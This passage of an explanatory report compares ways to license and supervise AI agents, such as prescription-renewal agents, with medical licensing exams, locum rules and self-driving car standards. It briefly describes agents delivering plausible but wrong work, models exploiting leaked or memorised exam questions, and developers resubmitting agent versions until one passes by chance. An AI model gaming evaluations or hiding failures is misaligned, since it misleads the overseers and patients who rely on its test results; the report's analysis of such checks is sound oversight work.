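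The scores also don't show how dangerous the mistakes were. On the 1-to-5 scale, a 3 can mean the right kind of disease with the wrong cause, while a 1 means that following the diagnosis would probably harm the patient, but both count as wrong. If most of the 17% that MAI-DxO got wrong were 3s and most of the physicians' errors were 1s, the system's real advantage would be larger than it looks, and smaller if the reverse were true. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which real patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That will test how the system does in conversation with patients, but it won't show the effect on their health unless the researchers also follow what happens to them.

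### Freelance work

Outside medicine, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which judges consider its work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so a regulator who bars agents from a job because they do it worse than people needs to repeat the comparison often.

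To know how far 41.3% is from human performance, we would need human freelancers' scores under the same rules. A second, equally skilled freelancer who did every project would score about 50% if judges always preferred one version, but might score 90% or more if judges treated all competent work as equally good. A score of 41.3% therefore should not be read as an error rate of 58.7%.

Judges of quality can also miss faults that appear only later, such as a spreadsheet that works with this year's figures but breaks with next year's. And agents get no credit in the score for noticing that they failed, even though an agent that admits it couldn't finish a project is much less of a problem than one that delivers something plausible but wrong.

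Where clients can recognise bad work, though, an agent may not need to match a professional. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and trying the agent first costs $25, including the client's time to inspect the result. If the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, the client still needs the freelancer 58.7% of the time and pays about $142 on average. Trying the agent first saves money on average as long as it succeeds more than one time in eight. At the 2025 rate of 2.5%, the client would have paid $220 on average, more than the freelancer alone would have cost. This reasoning doesn't apply to prescription renewals, because a patient can't inspect the decision and return it.

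### Errors that come all at once

An agent can be more dangerous than the people it replaces even if its error rate is the same. If 1,000 physicians each handle 100 renewals a year, and each renewal has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, we should expect 1,000 errors a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from 1,000, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100.

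Now suppose one agent handles all 100,000 decisions. It normally makes no errors, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that an update causes errors in 10% of its decisions. The expected number of errors is still 1,000 (0.1 × 10,000), but the actual number is either zero or about 10,000.

Physicians' errors aren't independent either, because some physicians are worse than others. But this makes little difference, because one physician's bad habits don't spread to the other 999. If each physician had a one-in-ten chance of being a bad one who gets 10% of cases wrong, and the rest never erred, total errors would still be about 1,000, give or take 100.

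The difference matters because hospitals and pharmacies can correct only so many errors a year. If they can correct 2,000 before anyone suffers lasting harm, they can correct all of the physicians' errors. But in one year out of ten, the agent makes 8,000 more errors than they can correct, an average of 800 uncorrected errors a year.

Using several companies' agents may not spread the risk much. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data and built on similar models may come to behave alike, and that many firms depend on a few cloud and model providers, whose failure would affect them all. Their claim that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional is too strong, because in *Helling v. Carey*, the glaucoma case, a whole profession had failed to test younger patients without anyone planning it.

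One advantage of a shared fault is that it can be easy to find and fix. If an update makes 10% of decisions wrong, an expert who checks 50 of them at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A deployer that withdraws the update after a trial on 1,000 cases causes about 100 errors, instead of 10,000 over 100,000 cases. Nobody can correct 100 bad physicians that quickly. But such a check would probably miss a fault that affects only one patient in 10,000. A threshold for an agent should therefore limit both its average error rate and the number of cases a new version may handle before experts have checked a sample.

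### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses human drivers as a benchmark for machines. It requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles. Reed and colleagues explain that these principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

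A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive 5% of all miles and cause 35% of crashes. Everyone else causes the other 65% over 95% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 32% below the average (0.65 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.68). A self-driving car 10% safer than the average driver would then fail the careful driver test, even though replacing average drivers with it would prevent crashes.

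Many people want an even stricter test. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some heard that the risk came from human drivers, and others that it came from self-driving vehicles. Respondents tolerated self-driving vehicles as readily as human drivers only if the vehicles were four to five times as safe. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

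Part of this demand is reasonable. A software fault could affect every car of the same model on the same day, and passengers can't do anything about it. A safety margin also protects the public if the company's safety figures are too optimistic. These reasons might justify requiring a car to be twice as safe, or limiting how many cars receive an update at once. They hardly justify requiring it to be a hundred times as safe, which probably reflects discomfort with machines more than the number of people they would injure.

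A strict standard also leads to more deaths if it delays a system that is already better than people. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, early release saved more lives in the long run, in some cases hundreds of thousands.

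The same argument applies to prescriptions. Suppose physicians get 2% of renewals wrong and an agent gets 1.5% wrong. If a regulator demands an error rate of 0.5% and the company needs three years to reach it, then at 100,000 renewals a year, patients suffer 500 extra errors annually, or 1,500 in total. Patients who can't get an appointment in the meantime lose even more.

But this assumes that the agent's error rate is 1.5%. If the tests leave a one-in-three chance that it is 4%, the expected rate is about 2.3%, and patients are better off with the physicians. The regulator then has a good reason to wait for better evidence, but gathering it needn't take three years. A few months in which physicians check every decision before it takes effect could show which rate is right, and patients would have access to the agent in the meantime.

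## How do licensing exams set a pass mark, and would one work for an AI agent?

Physicians can check an agent's decisions for a few months, but somebody first has to decide that the agent is good enough to try on real patients. Exams help settle this for doctors. Most doctors in the United States take the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In Britain, many doctors who qualified abroad take a two-part test called PLAB, which the General Medical Council (GMC) runs. PLAB 1 has 180 multiple-choice questions. In PLAB 2, candidates go round 16 "stations", most with an actor playing a patient.

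Step 2 CK, the USMLE's test of clinical knowledge, is scored from 1 to 300. According to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025), the pass mark rose from 214 to 218 on July 1, 2025. The committee that raised it considered recommendations from panels of physicians and educators, surveys on whether the old mark was right, trends in candidates' performance, and the precision of the scores. The list doesn't include how often doctors with a given score make mistakes in practice, so the pass mark doesn't correspond to a maximum acceptable error rate.

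### The Angoff method

Many panels set a pass mark with the Angoff method, which the GMC uses for PLAB 1. The judges first agree on what a borderline candidate, someone only just competent, is like. For each question, each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Judges who struggle with that can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get it right (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023, *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*). The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages.

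Here is an invented exam on prescription renewals with three judges and four questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which blood test to check before renewing a blood pressure tablet | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| What to do when a patient on a blood thinner reports bruising | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| How to adjust a dose for failing kidneys | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
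| Whether two rarely combined drugs interact | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **2.90** | **2.30** | **2.45** | **2.55** |

The pass mark is 2.55 out of 4, or about 64%, which is the score these judges expect from a barely competent doctor. Judge A alone would have set it at 72.5% and judge B at 57.5%. A pass mark of 64% doesn't mean that a doctor may mishandle 36% of patients, because examiners choose questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones, and many real cases are easier.

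Tavakol and colleagues quote critics who accuse judges of "pulling the probabilities from thin air". Research has found that judges overestimate how well candidates will do on hard questions and underestimate how well they will do on easy ones. These errors cancel out only if the exam has the right balance of hard and easy questions. In Tavakol and colleagues' own study of two 90-question tests, the judges' estimates were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with how students at each judge's own pass mark would probably have answered.

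Discussion can also move the pass mark a long way. Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, had 14 doctors set a mark for South Korea's 320-question medical licensing exam, using a simpler version of the Angoff method in which judges answer only yes or no for each question. Their first vote gave a pass mark of 217. After five rounds, in a process that took over 13 hours, it was 198. The lower mark would have passed about 230 more of the 3,305 candidates. Between rounds the judges saw each other's votes and the share of candidates who would pass, so they may have corrected bad estimates, or they may have been reluctant to fail 12% of candidates.

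### The Hofstee compromise

In the Hofstee method, each judge openly states the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. The organisers draw a line on a graph of failure rate against pass mark, from the lowest mark and highest failure rate to the highest mark and lowest failure rate. They then plot the share of candidates who would fail at each mark. The pass mark is where the line and the curve cross.

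In the second Korean round, the lowest and highest pass marks the judges would accept averaged 60.6% and 66.7%, and the lowest and highest failure rates averaged 3.4% and 10.1%. The resulting pass mark was 63.8%, or 204 points, which would have failed 6.7% of candidates. The exam's actual pass mark, fixed at 60%, failed 3.4%. Kim and colleagues consider both methods easier to defend than a round number with no justification.

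The compromise makes sense for a country that needs new doctors every year and has thousands of candidates with similar training. It would be a poor way to set a pass mark for AI agents. If five out of six agents fail an exam, the 83% failure rate is no reason to lower the mark. The panel would need to base the mark on what the job requires, even if no current agent could pass.

### Candidates near the pass mark

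A candidate who took the same exam with different questions would get a slightly different score. The standard error of measurement describes the size of this variation. About two thirds of a candidate's scores would fall within one standard error of their true level. USMLE (2024) reports that the standard error for Step 2 CK is about 5 points.

Suppose a candidate's true level is 213, five points below the pass mark. If the errors follow a bell curve, this candidate passes about 16% of the time and has a 50% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A candidate whose true level is 223 fails about 16% of the time.

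The GMC adds one standard error to the Angoff mark to protect patients from candidates who pass by luck, according to its *Your results* page. A candidate one standard error below the Angoff mark then has only about a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, or 9% over four attempts. But a candidate exactly at the Angoff mark, whom the judges consider just competent, fails about 84% of the time.

AI developers could exploit luck more easily than human candidates can. A developer could submit 20 versions of an agent with slightly different instructions, each with a true score one standard error below the pass mark. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one version passed.

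### When strengths can't offset weaknesses

In the invented exam above, a candidate who ignores the bruising but answers the other three questions correctly scores 3 and passes. The mark for knowing about a rare drug interaction makes up for a mistake that could kill someone.

PLAB 2 limits this kind of trade-off. According to the GMC's *Understanding your results* page, candidates must reach an overall mark and also pass a minimum number of stations. To set the minimum, the examiners plot every candidate's total score against the number of stations they passed, fit a line, and read off how many stations a candidate at the overall pass mark typically passes, rounding up any fraction.

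*A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) analysed 32,234 results from January 2024 to November 2025. Candidates usually had to pass 9 or 10 of the 16 stations, and occasionally 11. Of these candidates, 5.9% reached the overall mark but failed because they passed too few stations.

Even so, a candidate can fail six or seven stations and still pass, regardless of which ones. Britain's practical driving test is stricter about danger. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and pass, but fails for a single serious or dangerous fault.

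An exam for a renewal agent could adopt the driving test's rule and fail any agent that renews a blood thinner after a patient reports bleeding. The result would still depend partly on luck. In an exam of 180 cases that resemble ordinary prescriptions, a doctor who makes one severe error in 550 prescriptions, the rate that pharmacists found in English general practices, would fail about 28% of the time. A doctor who makes severe errors ten times as often would fail 96% of the time. Examiners can catch more bad candidates by including more dangerous cases than occur in normal work, but then the exam no longer measures how often the errors happen at work.

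### Do higher scores mean fewer deaths?

Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, compared the Step 2 CK scores of 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad with deaths among their patients in 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that each extra point was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate, and a difference of one standard deviation, about 20 points, with a 4% lower rate.

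Later studies found similar effects. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors who had trained in the United States or abroad. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's combined USMLE score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. Since 2.7% of the patients died, that is about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 1% to 11%, so the benefit could be very small.

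In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied a specialist exam that doctors take after training. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The top scorers also called in specialists 2.4% more often, so they may have been slightly better at knowing when to ask for help. The same doctors' ratings from their training programmes predicted none of the outcomes.

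An American Board of Internal Medicine study followed more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took the board's continuing assessment (ABIM, 2025). Almanac, a publication about continuing education for health professionals, puts the difference in seven-day deaths between the top and bottom quarters at 8%.

These studies can't prove that the knowledge the exam tests saves lives, because doctors who score well may also be more careful, and nobody can assign exam scores at random. Exam bodies also did some of the research themselves, including the studies by Abulela and colleagues and by the American Board of Internal Medicine. But studies of different exams and different groups of doctors have found results of a similar size, so the scores probably do carry some information about the quality of care.

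These studies don't justify any particular pass mark. Nearly all the doctors in them had passed, so the data can't show how patients would have fared with doctors who failed. There is also no evidence that quality drops suddenly just below the mark. If Norcini and colleagues' estimate holds near the pass mark, and 2.7% of patients die, a doctor who scored 218 would have about one fewer death per 4,600 patients than a doctor who scored 214.

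Exams are useful for doctors partly because it is so hard to judge a doctor by patients' outcomes. The doctors in Abulela and colleagues' study averaged 87 patients and just over two deaths each, far too few to tell a bad doctor from an unlucky one. If a renewal agent handles 100,000 requests a year, experts can check a large sample of its decisions. An exam is therefore more useful for deciding whether an agent may start than for judging it a year later.

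### Questions that are hard for people and easy for models

An Angoff panel works because its members have met borderline doctors. Nobody has comparable experience with borderline AI agents, and a panel can't assume that agents find the same questions hard that people do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which reviews studies comparing language models with people, reports that in one study GPT-3.5's results ranked questions by difficulty much as people's did, with a correlation of 0.83, but that the match varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

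Suppose half of a 100-question exam tests recall of facts, and the other half tests whether the candidate notices that important information is missing. A borderline doctor gets 60% of the recall questions and 80% of the others right, so the pass mark is 70. An agent gets 98% and 46%, scores 72, and passes. Yet renewing a prescription safely may depend mostly on noticing what the pharmacy record leaves out. A separate minimum for each half would fail this agent, but only if the examiners had guessed beforehand where it was weak.

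Examiners can leave a lot out of exams for people, because candidates share years of training and ordinary human abilities. A doctor who can name the right blood test will almost certainly also realise that a patient sounds confused, or that two records belong to different people with the same name. The AI model running Anthropic's vending machine sold goods at a loss, a mistake few examiners would think to test for in a human shopkeeper.

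Even a person who passes Step 2 CK or PLAB 1 hasn't shown that they can work alone. USMLE describes Step 2 CK as testing the knowledge needed to care for patients under supervision, and assesses readiness for unsupervised practice in Step 3. The GMC sets the PLAB 1 pass mark at the level of a doctor entering the second year of Britain's Foundation Programme, a training post with senior colleagues on hand. An agent that passed PLAB 1 would have matched the knowledge of a junior doctor who still has supervision.

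### Questions in the training data

People also try to memorise leaked questions, but it doesn't seem to help them much on PLAB 1. The GMC's *External Examiner Report* for 2024 says that reused questions become only very slightly easier, and that a question may have to appear in up to 20 sittings before the change is detectable. Cope and Cullen explain in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025* that PLAB 2 examiners withdraw a station if unusually high pass rates suggest a leak. The USMLE will offer fewer test dates from 2028 to protect its scores, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE Issues Letter to Address Transition to Designated Test Dates* (2026).

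A model can absorb a question, its answer and every online discussion of it during training, and every copy of the model then has the same advantage. An agent with internet access might also look up the answer during the exam. Examiners therefore need new questions for each sitting, but they have no statistics on how hard new questions are. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to try the questions out on large groups of real test-takers. This is slow and expensive, and it gives people a chance to leak the questions.

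Examiners could set a pass mark for agents without using statistics on how difficult people find the questions. A panel could classify the actions in each case as acceptable, minor errors or serious errors, then set a limit on each kind of error instead of predicting a borderline score.

### Good answers alone, poor results with users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether people who consult a language model benefit from its medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

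When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't act on it.

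The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all came out in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But an exam that supplies all the symptoms in the question wouldn't show whether they are.

Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients didn't predict the failures they saw with real people, so simulated users may be a poor substitute. A simulated patient may describe its symptoms too clearly and follow advice too readily. Human actors need supervision too. Cope and Cullen report that the GMC produced 782 reports on its actors in 2025 after reviewing them on video, and dropped some who kept departing from their roles. Examiners of AI agents could similarly compare simulated patients with recordings of real ones, and replace any simulated patients that are unrealistically helpful.

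### The same task, five times

Candidates usually answer each question on a licensing exam once. A single answer can be misleading for an agent, which may approve a renewal request on one attempt and refuse an identical one on the next.

Suppose two agents each score 60% on an exam with 100 tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40. The second has a 60% chance of success at every task. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 60 tasks, and the second on only about eight (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). The first agent is much easier to use safely, because a deployer can find the 40 tasks it fails and give them to a person.

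Inconsistency is also dangerous when users can try again. If an agent has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe renewal each time, a patient who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8⁵).

Errors also add up over long tasks, such as a ten-step online purchase. If the steps are independent and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To complete 95% of its purchases, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Real steps are rarely independent, and an agent that notices and corrects an early mistake can do better than this, while one that builds on the mistake can do more damage than a simple failure would.

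In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. They used twelve measures to assess whether an agent behaves consistently, handles technical faults and reworded instructions, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids harmful violations.

Their consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. With five runs per task, the first agent in the example above would score 1 and the second about 0.23 on average. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

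Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most models coped well with faults such as a failed connection, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

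Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on the general tasks they had become no better at telling their successes from their failures. If an agent gets 80% of cases right and reports 80% confidence every time, its confidence is accurate on average, but a deployer can't use it to decide which cases to escalate to a person.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The tests also covered only two kinds of work, and a language model judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent too, so the gap may shrink as models improve. Until then, a single run is weak evidence that an agent will do the same thing again.

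### An exam for a renewal agent

Examiners could start from templates and change the drugs, test results and wording for each sitting. Physicians would have to check the answers, because a faulty answer key can fail a good agent. In the original version of the customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. Human exams need such checks too. After one PLAB 1 sitting in 2024, the GMC's exam board discussed 23 of the 180 questions.

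Simulated patients would forget their medicines, mention bruises only if asked, and describe them in everyday language. The agent would face each case several times, with the same facts in different words. If renewing a prescription could cause a haemorrhage, one approval in five attempts would fail the agent, whatever its average score. The exam would also need separate limits on wrong refusals and needless escalations, because otherwise an agent could pass by sending every patient to a doctor.

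The pass would apply only to the version of the agent that took the exam, including its instructions and the records it can access. A developer can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, much faster than a doctor's knowledge usually changes, so each new version would have to retake the exam with new cases. Examiners would count failed attempts so that a developer couldn't keep submitting versions until one passed by chance. If the agent works through 200 cases five times each, and a physician needs two minutes to judge each result, a retest takes about 33 hours of a physician's time. A large deployer could afford that, and a language model could do the first round of marking if physicians checked a sample.

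Some proposals for licensing AI include board exams of this kind. Studies have suggested that doctors with higher exam scores harm fewer patients, but no study has yet shown this for AI agents. Until one does, a pass should allow an agent to start work only where a physician reviews each decision before release.

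## How do locum and trainee rules decide how much supervision is needed?

An agent that has passed an exam is much like a locum on the first morning of a placement, who is qualified but doesn't yet know the hospital's computer system, drug cupboards or staff.

*Workforce and patient safety*, a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, describes how this can affect patients. An 86-year-old woman, called Mary in the report, fell at home and bled into her chest. The locum doctor on her unit couldn't request a CT scan electronically because of access restrictions. She died two days after admission, with the scan still outstanding. An earlier scan might not have saved her, but the delay was partly due to the access restrictions, which a harder licensing exam would not have fixed.

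In another case, someone had turned off a ward's nightlights, and an 88-year-old man with dementia fell on his way to the toilet and broke his hip. The induction for temporary staff hadn't mentioned that the lights must stay on. HSSIB drew these cases from 30 serious incident reports, all involving temporary staff, so they can't show how often unfamiliarity causes harm or whether permanent staff cause less.

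### Rules for short-term doctors in England

NHS England, which runs the health service there, has published guidance for hospitals, general practices and agencies that use locums. Chapman and Cohen (2018), in *Supporting organisations engaging with locums and doctors in short-term placements*, describe what should happen at each stage:

- Before the first shift, the agency or employer confirms the doctor's identity, licence, language skills, insurance and criminal record, and looks for evidence of the skills this post requires. It also checks for restrictions on the doctor's practice and for alert notices, which warn NHS bodies about people who may endanger patients.
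- On arrival, the doctor shows photo identification and receives door codes, passwords, local protocols and the means to order tests.
- During the placement, a named person oversees the doctor's work. Every general practice should nominate a partner or clinical lead to monitor its locums, including any complaints about them.
- At the end, a senior colleague completes an exit report for the doctor and, where there is one, the agency.

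Each doctor also has a single "responsible officer", who gathers information from everywhere the doctor works. Every five years, this officer advises the GMC on whether the doctor should keep their licence.

Induction has to be good enough for safe care even if the locum works only one session. Hospitals that hire at short notice should have a shortened version ready. But under the guidance, the employer decides how closely to supervise a locum, as long as the oversight is "appropriate to the nature and duration of the placement". A consultant handing over at the end of a shift should tell the next one who the locums are and whether any of them needs extra supervision.

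Doctors who are new to the GMC's register, or returning after a long break, may have to work in an approved setting, in which case they cannot freelance as locums. According to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *NHS Employers Locums Guidance* (2021), a locum in a training post must have a named education supervisor, assessments during the placement and a report at the end. A locum consultant, who is fully trained, can hold a post for six months at first and twelve at most.

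Employers follow the early steps of this process better than the later ones. In *The use of locum doctors in the NHS*, by Allen, Ashcroft and colleagues (2024), hospitals and general practices reported that they complied well with the rules on checks and induction but much less well with those on exit reports. *Locum doctors in English general practices* reports a 2021 survey answered by 605 practices. Most were unfamiliar with the national guidance, and far fewer gave locums feedback than checked their documents. Only 16% of the practices contacted replied, and those that didn't may well know the guidance even less.

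Chapman and Cohen call the response rate for exit forms "extremely low". Some employers have linked the form to payment by building it into the locum's timesheet. Without a completed form, the next hospital can confirm that a locum is a doctor but may not learn that the last hospital had doubts about her work.

### From a supervisor in the room to one on the phone

Australia's rules are more exact about the supervision itself. The *Supervised practice framework* (2022) from Ahpra, the country's health practitioner regulator, covers nurses, dentists, physiotherapists and others who have to practise under supervision. They may have trained abroad, taken a long break, moved to a different field or been the subject of a complaint. The framework doesn't apply to newly qualified doctors in their intern year or to doctors in specialist training.

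It has four levels. The last column below suggests a rough equivalent for an AI agent that renews prescriptions.

| Level | Where the supervisor is | Who is responsible for the patients | Rough equivalent for a renewal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the room, observing all care | Mainly the supervisor | A physician reviews every decision before release |
| Indirect 1 | In the workplace, able to step in | Both | A physician reviews risky renewals before release and can halt the others |
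| Indirect 2 | On the phone, able to come in | Mainly the supervisee | A physician answers escalations at once, reviews cases after release, and can take over |
| Remote | On the phone | Mainly the supervisee | A physician answers escalations and reviews cases after release |

The equivalents are loose because physical distance means little for software. A physician 500 miles away can block a renewal as easily as one in the next room. The level of supervision depends on whether she sees the decision before it reaches the patient and how quickly she can stop the agent if something goes wrong.

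The starting level depends on why the person needs supervision and how risky that makes their work. The professional boards that apply the framework also consider the setting, how close colleagues are, and how well the supervisee recognises their own weaknesses. For registration matters, they also consider qualifications and experience. Higher risk means more direct supervision and more frequent and detailed reports.

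Ahpra sets no general number of cases after which supervision loosens. Each supervisee has an individual arrangement, and moving to the next level may depend on showing the competence the profession expects of new entrants. The approved supervisor assesses this, but the board usually has to agree to the change. Someone supervised because of a complaint stays at the same level until the board changes the conditions.

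Leaving this to judgement has an advantage over counting, because a supervisor can notice that a nurse's first 30 patients were all easy. But it also relies heavily on the supervisor's honesty. Supervisees often nominate their own supervisor and pay any costs, including the supervisor's fee, which gives the supervisor a reason to be lenient. Ahpra tries to prevent this by requiring both to declare financial and personal ties. The board must approve the supervisor and can take action against one who doesn't do the job in good faith.

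### Trusting a trainee with one task at a time

American hospitals use similar levels for residents, the doctors in specialist training. The council that accredits their training programmes distinguishes direct supervision, indirect supervision (the supervisor is immediately available) and oversight (the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback). First-year residents start under direct supervision. Their teachers decide when each is ready for more independence, so these levels also depend on judgement.

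Supervision can be set for each task rather than for a trainee's whole job. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing clinical work into entrustable professional activities, tasks that a supervisor hands over once she trusts the trainee to do them. On a common version of the supervision scale, the trainee first only watches, then does the task with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor nearby, then alone, and finally supervises others. The same trainee might admit patients with pneumonia alone and still need a senior doctor in the room when telling a family that someone is dying.

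This approach suits AI agents well because their competence is uneven. A clinic could let an agent renew blood pressure tablets and review those renewals after release, while a physician still checked every blood thinner renewal beforehand. Supervisors also consider whether a trainee is honest and knows when to ask for help, which matters as much for an agent that has to escalate difficult cases.

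Experienced doctors go through a shorter version of this when they move. American hospitals grant doctors "privileges", or permission to carry out particular kinds of treatment. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of these hospitals, has long required them to conduct a focused review of a doctor's work after granting a new privilege, even when a surgeon has performed the operation for decades elsewhere. Colleagues may watch the first operations or read the charts, and the hospital decides how many cases they review.

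Reviewing a small number of cases can reveal only very poor performance. A doctor who makes a serious error in 5% of cases has a 60% chance of getting through a ten-case review without one, and a 21% chance of getting through a 30-case review. A colleague watching an operation can also notice hesitation, clumsy technique and near misses, so she learns more from ten operations than she would by counting serious errors alone. A physician reading an agent's approvals and refusals sees much less of its work, and so needs to review more cases. Utah's trials of AI prescribing tie the level of review to a number of cases.

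### How safe are locums?

If unfamiliarity were very dangerous, we would expect locums' patients to die more often. *Association Between Treatment by Locum Tenens Internal Medicine Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Blumenthal et al., 2017) compared 38,475 American hospital admissions under locums with about 1.78 million under regular physicians. All the patients had Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The study adjusted for differences between patients and compared doctors within the same hospital.

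Within 30 days, 8.83% of the locums' patients had died, compared with 8.70% of the other patients. The adjusted difference was 0.14 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.45). The top of that range is 4.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients for locums, nearly three times the 1.6 in-hospital deaths per 1,000 that Abulela and colleagues associated with one standard deviation in licensing exam scores. The study therefore makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out one that would matter.

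Locums' patients also stayed 0.43 days longer and cost $124 more in physicians' services. They were one percentage point less likely to return to hospital within 30 days, perhaps because of the longer stay.

Hospitals that used locums less often had somewhat higher death rates, according to Harvard Medical School's *When the Doctor's Away*. Blumenthal suggested that these hospitals might be remote, short of money, or lacking the support that helps a temporary doctor fit in. The third would mean that hospitals get safer at using locums with practice, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

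*Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors* (Grigoroglou, Walshe and colleagues, 2024) analysed the records of about 3.6 million patients of family doctors in England. Locums prescribed antibiotics in 10.6% of consultations and permanent doctors in 9.0%. Locums ordered tests slightly less often (2.8% against 3.2%) and made slightly fewer referrals (3.9% against 4.3%). The study found no evidence of a difference on eight of eleven measures of hazardous prescribing.

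One of these measures is how often doctors leave out a stomach-protecting drug when they give an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient aged 65 or over. Locums left it out in 58.3% of cases and permanent doctors in 56.5%. A rule that newcomers must do no worse than permanent staff would therefore allow them to omit this recommended precaution more than half the time.

Ferguson, Stringer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 130 locums, colleagues and patients for *Locum doctor working and quality and safety*. Some locums said they ordered extra tests and referrals because they expected to take the blame if anything went wrong. The general practice records, however, show fewer of both. The interviews included hospital locums, who may behave differently, but records are better evidence of how often doctors order tests.

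The interviews are more useful for explaining how a new workplace causes errors. One locum said that each of the four hospitals where they worked had different store cupboards and a different code for paging colleagues. A practice manager said that locums prescribed drugs that weren't the practice's first choice and made referrals that the local health service didn't fund, leaving permanent staff to sort out the problems. Unfamiliarity sometimes helped, though. One patient said that a locum who was new to her case ordered the tests that led to the right treatment.

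Allen and colleagues concluded that any harm from using locums probably comes more from how hospitals and practices organise their work than from the doctors' competence. That fits the small differences in prescribing, but the evidence from English hospitals is thin. The team tried to compare locums with permanent doctors at two hospitals but had trouble identifying which entries in the records came from locums.

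Being new to the job may be more dangerous than being new to a hospital. AJMC's *Higher Patient Mortality Rates for First-Year Hospitalists* (2017) reports on a study in which patients of first-year hospitalists, doctors who specialise in looking after hospital inpatients, were more likely to die than patients of more experienced colleagues. This is a reason to supervise beginners closely, but neither this study nor the locum research tested different amounts of supervision, so neither shows whether a hospital should check a newcomer's first ten cases or first hundred.

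### An agent's induction

Before an agent handles real patients at a new clinic, the staff could test it on invented ones. One patient's record might list a drug that a hospital stopped last week, and another might have an allergy entered in the notes instead of the allergy field. If the agent misses either, the clinic knows that something is wrong with the agent or its connection to the records.

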